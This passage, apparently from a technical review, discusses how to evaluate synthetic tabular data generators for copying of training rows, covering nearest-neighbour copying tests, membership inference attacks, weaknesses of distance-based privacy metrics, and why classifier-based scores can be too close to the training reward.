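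Meehan, Chaudhuri and Dasgupta (2020) showed in *A Non-Parametric Test to Detect Data-Copying in Generative Models* that standard quality measures can miss copying. Their generator placed a small bell curve on each training point and drew new points from the curves. Narrowing the curves gradually turned it from a reasonable model into one that copied the training points. The Fréchet distance and a measure that counts samples in different regions gave practically the same value for the best-fitting curves and for much narrower ones. A third measure, which reports precision and recall, barely changed. All three compare the generated samples with the training data as a whole, and copying leaves the overall proportions intact.

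### Tests for copied training data

To detect copying, developers need held-out rows, which are real rows that the generator has never used. They can then compare each generated row's distance to the nearest training row with its distance to the nearest held-out row. If the generator has learned only general patterns and the two sets are the same size, its rows should be about equally close to both. With nine training rows for every held-out row, the nearest real row would be a training row 90% of the time even without copying. *CoRTeC* (2026), a privacy method for synthetic tables, therefore uses a random subset of 6,513 training rows to match the 6,513 held-out rows of the Adult dataset.

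*A Systematic Evaluation of Generative Models on Tabular Transportation Data* (2025) measures the distance from each real row to the nearest generated row. It then divides the distance for training rows by the distance for held-out rows at chosen percentiles, and a ratio well below 1 indicates overfitting. It uses percentiles because typically only a small share of training rows is exposed, and an average could hide them.

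Meehan and colleagues turn the comparison into a statistical test:

1. For every generated sample and every held-out sample, find the distance to the nearest training sample.
2. Pair each generated sample with each held-out one, and count the share of pairs in which the generated sample is farther from the training data.
3. Compare that share with 0.5, the value expected if the generator matches the real distribution.

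With m generated and n held-out samples, the test statistic is

Z = (share − 0.5) / √((m + n + 1) / (12mn)).

A strongly negative Z indicates copying, and a strongly positive one indicates that the generator fits the data poorly. If the share is 0.45, Z is −3.9 with 1,000 samples of each kind but only −1.2 with 100, which could easily be chance. The formula assumes no two distances are equal, so mostly categorical tables need a correction for ties.

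A generator can copy in one region and fit poorly in another, and the two effects can cancel out. Meehan and colleagues therefore also divide the data into regions and test each one. For a generator of handwritten digits, Z was −8.5 in one region and +3.3 in another. They also tested BigGAN on three classes of photograph. Its images were closer to the training images than new photographs were, except when the variety setting was near its highest. With only 50 held-out photographs per class, they could use at most three regions.

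The held-out rows must also be new to the scorers. Otherwise, rewards could draw the generator towards those rows and make copying of the training data harder to detect. If the scorers have their own real rows, as recommended earlier, the run needs three separate sets, one each for the generator, the scorers and the final tests.

### Membership inference and its limits

Membership inference measures exposure of the training records more directly. In *CoRTeC*, the attacker receives 900 generated rows and 3,000 real candidates, half of them from the training data, and must identify which ones. The paper runs four attacks, based on nearest distances, exact matches, a trained classifier and likelihood ratios. It notes that how well such attacks bound leakage depends on how strong they are.

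The choice of attack can greatly change how much leakage a test detects. In *The Inadequacy of Similarity-based Privacy Metrics*, Ganev and De Cristofaro (2023) tried three established attacks on the same generators, targeting one unusual record in a small version of the Adult table. Against one generator, two of the attacks reached an AUC of 0.95 and the third only 0.66. Against another, the AUCs were 0.65, 0.80 and 0.56. The attacks required between 500 and 2,000 trained models and took up to 124 hours, so few developers could run them in every round.

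An average can also hide serious exposure of a few people. If an attack identifies 1% of the training records with certainty and can only guess about the rest, its AUC is 0.01 + 0.99 × 0.5 = 0.505. That is within the range that Long and colleagues found with separate pools.

Distance-based attacks have a further weakness. As *PRIVET* (2025) explains, a record in a crowded part of the data is close to generated samples whether or not the generator trained on it. The raw distance therefore depends more on how crowded the region is than on whether the record was in the training data. Comparing it with the distance to other real records reduces this problem.

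Near-duplicates make training and held-out records harder to tell apart. *Near-Duplicate Families Break Exact-Record Membership Inference* (2026) cites earlier findings that a record's exposure depends heavily on similar records in the training data. In the Beijing table, a held-out hour may have near-duplicates in the training set, so an attack could mistake it for a training record. Such errors would pull the AUC towards 0.5 even if the generator copied heavily. The split by week suggested earlier would reduce this effect.

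A successful attack shows that the generator contains traces of real records, but it doesn't prove scorer leakage, which begins when the scorer memorises generated records. The traces could have come from the initial fine-tuning, or from the log-odds reward, which can favour copies even when the scorer is trained on one pool of samples and ranks another. To check for these causes, developers should run the same attack on the generator before the loop and on a matching run with separate pools.

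### What remains usable in distance measures

Ganev and De Cristofaro examined three measures that commercial providers use to certify synthetic tables as private: the number of exact copies of training rows, the distance from each synthetic row to its nearest training row, and the ratio of that distance to the distance to the second-nearest training row. A table passes if its rows are no closer to the training data than held-out rows are, usually judged by the average or the 5th percentile of the distances.

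They built a table that passes all three tests while revealing every outlier in the training data. It contains a slightly altered copy of each outlier, plus one ordinary point repeated five times for every training row. If outliers make up a tenth of the training data, their copies are only about 2% of this table. The 5th percentile therefore falls among the repeated points, and the test doesn't detect the copies. Testing region by region would help only if the held-out data had enough rows near the outliers, and outliers are by definition rare.

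They also showed that an attacker who can repeatedly query both the generator and the test results can reconstruct 78 to 100% of the training outliers. This attack doesn't affect developers who keep the test results private, but the constructed table is a problem for anyone who relies on a passing test result.

*The DCR Delusion* (2025) supports the criticism with experiments on several kinds of generator. It finds no clear relation between a table's distance from its training data and its vulnerability to membership inference, and recommends using membership inference instead of distance. *A Consensus Privacy Metrics Framework for Synthetic Data* (2025) also advises against reporting similarity measures on their own as evidence of privacy.

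These criticisms apply to using distances to certify a table as safe. Distances can still help diagnose a training run. If the generated rows are much closer to training rows than to an equal number of held-out rows, and this excess grows from round to round, the generator is probably copying. Finding no excess does little to rule out copying. Examining the closest matches individually also helps, since a few people's copied records may not show up in a summary figure.

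### Classifiers as judges of classifier rewards

Many evaluations train a classifier to distinguish real rows from generated ones and treat an AUC near 0.5 as success. This AUC is weak evidence when the reward came from a similar classifier. Long and colleagues use a random forest for both the reward and the evaluation. They train the evaluation forest separately, so it can't reuse the scorer's memorised labels, but the two forests may miss the same faults. A generator trained to score well on the first is then likely to score well on the second. Long and colleagues therefore call this AUC "reward-adjacent" and don't treat it as fully independent evidence.

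A different name for the measure doesn't make it independent. Xu, Wei and Ma (2025), in *Distributional Evaluation of Generative Models via Relative Density Ratio*, propose evaluating generators with

r(x) = p_real(x) / (½p_real(x) + ½p_gen(x)).

This is exactly twice the ideal scorer's output D(x). Xu and colleagues estimate it with neural networks, which may detect faults that a random forest misses. But the researchers also find estimation errors where data are sparse, so a judge of this kind can be unreliable on the rare rows that leakage affects most.

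Measures that need no classifier provide better evidence. The Wasserstein distance is the least total movement needed to turn one distribution into the other, and comparing correlations between pairs of columns shows whether the generator has preserved relationships in the data. A generator that copies training rows can score well on both, so they need a copying test alongside them. When Long and colleagues reward closeness to real rows instead of using a classifier, distance measures are too similar to the reward to provide independent evidence.

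A practical alternative is to train a prediction model on the generated rows and test it on real rows that neither the generator nor the scorers have used. On the Adult dataset, the model predicts whether a person earns more than $50,000. Misleading the scorer doesn't improve the model's accuracy unless the generated rows also become more useful for the prediction. However, this test can miss copied training rows, which can be just as useful as the originals, and the loss of a rare occupation, which may not noticeably change the accuracy.
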